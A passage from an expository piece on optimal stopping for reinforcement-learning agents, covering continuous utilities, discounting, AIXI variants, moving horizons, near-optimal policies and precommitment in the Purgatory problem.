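A best policy can exist without full continuity, because a utility that jumps up in the limit doesn't rule one out. In the comments on the post, Mennen changes the example so that waiting forever is worth 1, and adds a third action that loses 1,000 utility if the agent takes it before stopping. This utility is discontinuous because the agent can still take the third action after any finite wait, but waiting forever is now the best policy.

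That assumes the agent trusts its future self. Suppose that at each later step it has a one-in-a-million chance of taking the third action by mistake. Waiting one more step then means an expected loss of about 0.001. At step 32, waiting would gain only 1/32 − 1/33, or about 0.00095, so the agent should stop there.

### An agent for any continuous utility

Wyeth and Hutter use compactness to define a version of AIXI that can have any continuous utility on histories. Like the original, the agent uses a universal prior and follows a policy that maximizes expected utility, but the environment doesn't have to provide rewards.

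An environment may stop producing percepts. If we interpret this as the agent's death, we must also define the agent's utilities for finite histories, and these must fit continuously with its utilities for infinite ones. Wyeth and Hutter also suggest interpreting it as ignorance about what comes next. The agent then evaluates an unfinished history by its worst possible continuation. For discounted rewards that are never negative and can be 0, the two interpretations give the same values, because every later reward in the worst continuation is 0.

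The death and ignorance interpretations can disagree if every reward is positive. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, action 1 always gives a reward of 1, while action 2 gives 2 but has a 50% chance of ending the interaction first. The steps have weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. If ending means death, always taking action 1 is worth 1 and always taking action 2 is worth 2/3. If ending means only that the agent doesn't know what comes next, the worst continuation still gives 1 at every step, so always taking action 2 is worth 4/3. An agent that assumes the worst would choose action 2, which may kill it, because the continuations it considers don't include death.

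### Which utilities are continuous

Any weighted sum of rewards between 0 and 1 is continuous if its weights have a finite total, because the total weight after step n shrinks to 0 as n grows. The weights 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16, ... therefore guarantee a best policy, just as discounting with γ = 0.9 does.

A utility that gives 1 to streams with infinitely many rewards and 0 to all others is discontinuous everywhere, because any prefix can continue with endless 1s or endless 0s. The long-run average is discontinuous for the same reason.

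Both utilities can leave an agent without a best policy, even if every reward is 0 or 1. Suppose the agent gets no rewards before stopping, and stopping at step t leads to endless rewards with probability 1 − 1/t and to no rewards otherwise. Under either utility, stopping at step t has an expected utility of 1 − 1/t and never stopping has 0, as in the original problem. Wyeth and Hutter warn that goals about the infinite tail of a history often have no best policy.

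Overtaking and limit-discounted utility don't help with the original problem either. Both rank each stopping time above the one before.

Lattimore and Hutter also allow weights with an infinite total, such as a weight of 1 on every step, if the expected remaining reward under each policy shrinks to 0. This condition is too weak, because the proof works only if the remaining reward shrinks at a common rate for all policies. The stopping problem meets the condition, since no reward remains after an agent stops and an agent that never stops gets none. But at every step some policy still has a reward of almost 1 to come, so there is no common rate.

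### How long a discounting agent waits

With discounting, stopping at step t is worth

γᵗ⁻¹(1 − 1/t).

Waiting one more step multiplies the weight by γ and raises the reward from (t − 1)/t to t/(t + 1). The agent gains by waiting if

γt/(t + 1) > (t − 1)/t.

Multiplying both sides by t(t + 1) gives γt² > t² − 1, so waiting pays exactly when

t < 1/√(1 − γ).

At γ = 0.9 the right-hand side is about 3.16, so the agent waits at steps 1, 2 and 3 and stops at step 4. At γ = 0.99 it is exactly 10, so the agent is indifferent between stopping at step 10 and at step 11.

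| Discount factor | Best step to stop | Reward | Discounted value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 4 | 0.75 | 0.547 |
| 0.99 | 10 or 11 | 0.9 or 0.909 | 0.822 |
| 0.999 | 32 | 0.969 | 0.939 |
| 0.9999 | 100 or 101 | 0.99 or 0.990 | 0.980 |

As γ approaches 1, the wait and the longest delay an agent will accept for endless rewards both grow without limit, but the wait grows slowly. When 1 − γ becomes a hundred times smaller, the wait becomes only about ten times longer.

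No single policy is best for every γ close to 1. Such a policy always exists in a Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions, but here the reward depends on t, so the process needs infinitely many states.

The drawback of discounting is that someone has to choose γ. Hutter points out that any way of giving later rewards less weight introduces a time scale, which is about 1/(1 − γ) steps for a constant γ. If the process really has a 10% chance of ending after each step, γ = 0.9 isn't arbitrary, since even an undiscounted agent should stop at step 4. But if the process is certain to continue, an agent with γ = 0.9 gets 0.75 when it could have had 0.99 by waiting until step 100.

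### Fixed and moving horizons

An agent can also ignore everything beyond some future step, its *horizon*. The result depends heavily on whether the horizon moves:

| How the agent treats the future | Stops at step | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Counts rewards up to step 100 equally | 100 | 0.99 |
| Counts only this step and the next | Never | 0 |
| At step t, counts rewards up to step 2t equally | Never | 0 |
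| Gives step t a weight of 1/t² | 2 | 0.5 |

With a fixed horizon, the agent's plans are consistent, but the designer has to know how long the agent will run. If someone switches it off after step 99, it gets nothing.

A moving horizon leads to inconsistent plans. At step 2, the agent that looks one step ahead plans to stop at step 3, where the reward is 2/3 instead of 1/2. At step 3 it sees a reward of 3/4 at step 4 and changes its plan, and it does this forever. Lattimore and Hutter call this an example of the worst behaviour that inconsistent discounting can cause. They add that game-playing programs that look a fixed number of moves ahead seldom have serious trouble of this kind, presumably because few games have such rewards.

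Hutter considers horizons that grow with the agent's age, and remarks that people of age k usually don't plan more than about the next k years. One version ignores rewards beyond some multiple of the agent's age. Another gives step t a weight of 1/t^α, for a fixed α. Hutter expects the two to behave similarly, but they give opposite results in the stopping problem. An agent that looks ahead to twice its age never stops, because 1 − 1/(2t) is always greater than 1 − 1/t. An agent that uses the weights 1/t^α stops at step 2 if α is above 1, which makes the total weight finite.

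The difference is that the weights 1/t^α belong to particular steps and don't change as the agent gets older. Lattimore and Hutter prove that an agent's plans are consistent in every environment exactly when the weights it uses at any later time are a constant multiple of its original weights for the same steps. If the weights also depend only on the length of the delay, they must be geometric, a result that goes back to the economist Robert Strotz in 1955.

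Small inconsistencies do little harm. Lattimore and Hutter show that the loss is limited by the sum of the differences between the weights the agent uses at successive steps. Rounding errors in γ and cutting off a discounted sum far enough ahead therefore have little effect. In the stopping problem, an agent with γ = 0.9 stops at step 4 even if it looks only one step ahead.

An agent that knows its weights will change can treat its future selves as other players in a game. In one of Lattimore and Hutter's examples, an agent can take a sure option that it values at 8 or start a plan that it values at 9. Its later self would abandon the plan, leaving a result that its current self values at only 5, so the agent should take the sure option.

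This approach solves the problem for the agent that looks one step ahead, but it doesn't fully determine what the agent does. Lattimore and Hutter use a version of the stopping problem in which the first two rewards are 1/2 and 2/3. The agent's successive selves have two stable arrangements. In one, the agent is ready to stop at every odd step, so it stops at step 1 and gets 1/2. In the other, it is ready to stop at every even step, so it stops at step 2 and gets 2/3. The first self can choose the better arrangement here, but in general it is unclear how the selves would settle on one. Lattimore and Hutter consider this another reason to use consistent weights.

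### Settling for almost the best

Mennen suggests a remedy for agents whose utility isn't continuous. At step 1, the agent picks a small positive ε, chooses any policy whose expected utility is within ε of the least upper bound, and follows it forever. With ε = 0.01, it could plan to stop at step 101 for a reward of about 0.9901, which is less than 0.01 below the bound. The agent needs no discounting, although the choice of ε is arbitrary.

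This works only if the agent keeps to its plan. At step 101 it could switch to a new plan that is also within 0.01 of the best, such as stopping at step 1,000, and at step 1,000 it could switch again. An agent that kept replanning could wait forever, even though each plan it chose was nearly optimal.

Discounting bounds this kind of loss. If the value of each action is at most δ below that of the best action available at that step, the agent's total loss is at most δ + γδ + γ²δ + ... = δ/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.9, losses of 0.01 at every step add up to at most 0.1. Without discounting, there is no such bound. The agent that always waits loses everything, even though it never takes an action whose limit is lower than the alternative's.

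Near-optimal policies are also easier to compute, because an agent that accepts a small loss doesn't have to detect exact ties between actions (Leike and Hutter, 2015, *On the Computability of AIXI*).

Leike and Hutter show that a program can find a policy within any chosen ε of the best if the agent knows its environment, a program can calculate the environment's probabilities and the discount weights, and the interaction never ends early. The policy-finding program ignores everything after the *effective horizon*, the point where the remaining steps have less than a fraction ε/2 of the total weight, and searches the finite number of possibilities before it. For ε = 0.01, the effective horizon is 51 steps at γ = 0.9 and 528 steps at γ = 0.99. Even 51 steps with two actions allow more than two quadrillion action sequences, so a brute-force search isn't practical.

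The effective horizon also matters for learning. In *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, Leike (2016) advises agents to explore for a whole effective horizon at a time instead of trying single random actions. In Hutter's holiday example, a single random day of work earns only one day off, so the agent wouldn't learn how much more a long stretch of work can earn.

AIXI doesn't know its environment, so its problem is harder. Leike and Hutter prove that a program can find a near-optimal policy for AIXI only in a weaker sense: its guesses eventually settle on a suitable action, but we can't tell when they have settled. The result also requires changing the usual definition of AIXI's value, which counts rewards only in histories that continue forever. An agent using the usual definition would choose a reward of 0.01 followed by an endless life without rewards over a reward of 1 after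 which the environment ends.

### Binding oneself in advance

Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003) describe a harsher version of the problem in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*. A man in Purgatory can spend tomorrow in Hell in exchange for the following two days in Heaven. A day in Heaven is as good as a day in Hell is bad, so he accepts. The next evening, before he can enter Heaven, he is offered two more days there for one more day in Hell. He accepts every such offer and spends eternity in Hell.

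If a day in Heaven is worth 1 and a day in Hell is worth −1, accepting n offers and then refusing gives a total of 2n − n = n. The supremum of these totals is infinite, so no policy comes within ε of it and Mennen's remedy doesn't work here. Discounting does work. The man should accept two offers if γ = 0.9 and twenty if γ = 0.99.

Arntzenius and colleagues consider it ad hoc to rule out such cases by requiring bounded utilities. They also reject the view that each of the man's choices is rational but the whole sequence is irrational. They argue that people make decisions one at a time, so someone who makes every choice rationally has done nothing wrong by the standards of decision theory. On their view, the man's problem is that he can't bind himself. If he could commit in advance to accept a thousand offers and refuse the next, he would come out a thousand days ahead.

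Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, challenges this defence, which depends on the assumption that we shouldn't hold a disaster against a decision rule if the rule leads to it only when agents can't bind themselves. Meacham shows that this assumption has surprising consequences for other debates in decision theory, and suggests rejecting it. *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* adds that agents in such cases can be exploited in the same way as agents with circular preferences, although their preferences have no obvious defect.

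Binding has drawbacks even when it is possible. A device that holds the agent to its plan when it would rather wait could also stop it from changing the plan for a good reason, such as learning that the rewards are about to end. The agent also has to decide what to commit to. The man in Purgatory can bind himself to accept any number of offers, but a larger number would always have been better.
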